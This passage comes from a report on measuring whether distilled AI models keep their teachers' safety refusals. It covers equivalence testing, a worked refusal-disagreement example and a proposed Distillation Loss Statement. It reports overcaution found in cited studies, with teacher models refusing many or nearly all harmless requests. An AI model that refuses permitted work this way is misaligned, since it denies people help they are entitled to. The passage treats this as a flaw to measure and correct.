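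The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. If the true net change is zero, the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of ruling out a change beyond each end of the margin. The test passes only if it rules out both, which has about a 60% chance. Raising that to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which takes about 39% more prompts. The formula includes the disagreement rate because only prompts on which the models disagree add to the uncertainty. If teacher and student disagree on 30% of borderline prompts, a 5-point margin takes 742 prompts and a 2-point margin takes 4,637 (calculated before rounding the constants). Models disagree most on borderline prompts, so an equivalence test needs more of them than it would of other prompts.

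Most published comparisons are too small to show whether the student keeps its teacher's safety boundaries. In 71% of those Singh collected, the data could show neither a difference between teacher and student nor equivalence within two points.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a teacher and a student on 1,000 harmful borderline prompts. The teacher refuses 900 and the student 890:

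| | Student refuses | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | 830 | 70 |
| Teacher answers | 60 | 40 |

The net loss is one point, but the models disagree on 130 prompts, or 13%. McNemar's statistic is $10^2/130 = 0.77$, so there is no significant difference. The equivalence interval is

$$-1.0 \pm 1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{130 - 0.1}}{1{,}000} \times 100 = -1.0 \pm 1.9 \text{ points}$$

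or −2.9 to +0.9. A developer who had chosen a 3-point margin can declare the refusal rates equivalent. One who had chosen 2 points can't, and would have needed about 2,010 prompts for even a 60% chance of doing so, assuming no true change. Even the 3-point result took some luck. If the student's true loss is one point, a test of this size passes only about 51% of the time.

Passing doesn't show that the two models have the same boundary, because the test limits only the net change. The teacher refuses 70 of the 110 harmful prompts that the student answers. The student would also have passed if each model had refused 150 prompts that the other answered. The models would then disagree on 30% of prompts, and the interval would be −2.8 to +2.8 points.

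To support a claim about the boundary, the developer has to set a separate limit on disagreement. The data are consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 15%. Some of that disagreement may be noise, which only repeated runs can reveal. The 70 lost refusals could also be spread across many topics or concentrated in one, such as self-harm. Since every prompt in the test is harmful, the result does not measure over-refusal.

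### The Distillation Loss Statement

Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model should include a short account of what it lost, called a Distillation Loss Statement. The template has eight items. For this example, with an English-language customer-service assistant as the imagined use, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Customer service in English, replacing the teacher |
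| Primary metric | Refusal of harmful borderline prompts: teacher 90%, student 89% |
| Critical capabilities beyond that metric | Refusing the particular prompts that the teacher refuses; answering harmless prompts that resemble them |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's refusals, with a net loss of less than 3 points (margin set before testing) |
| Stress distributions | 1,000 harmful borderline prompts in English |
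| Observed or unmeasured losses | Observed: 13% disagreement, including 70 harmful prompts that only the student answers. Unmeasured: over-refusal, other languages, jailbreaks, and how often the teacher disagrees with itself |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | The 60 prompts that only the student refuses are improvements. The 70 that only the student answers are not accepted until someone has reviewed them |
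| Deployment implication | Not yet a replacement for the teacher; test over-refusal and review the 70 prompts first |

The headline "99% of the teacher's refusal rate" would also be true of this student, but it would give a buyer no reason to ask about the 70 prompts. The statement is still only as good as the tests behind it, and Wang lets developers decide which losses matter.

Some of a teacher's behaviour isn't worth keeping, so counting every difference as a loss would penalise students for improving. Wang accepts this objection, and the template has a place for intended differences. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) gives an example. With one prompt template, a Gemma 3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and its student 10%, so copying the teacher perfectly would have more than tripled the student's refusals of such requests. The researchers switched to another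 prompt template, with which the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%, so copying the teacher would reduce these refusals. In *SafeSteer*, the teacher refused almost every harmless instruction, so it was also better that the students didn't copy it.

Developers can easily abuse this exception by calling almost any unwanted change a correction after seeing the results. The claim is more convincing if the developer named the unwanted behaviour before training, or if independent labels show that the student is right where the two models differ. The 60 extra refusals in the example meet the second condition, since all the prompts were harmful. If the student had also begun refusing harmless prompts that its teacher answers, those refusals would count as errors under the same labels.
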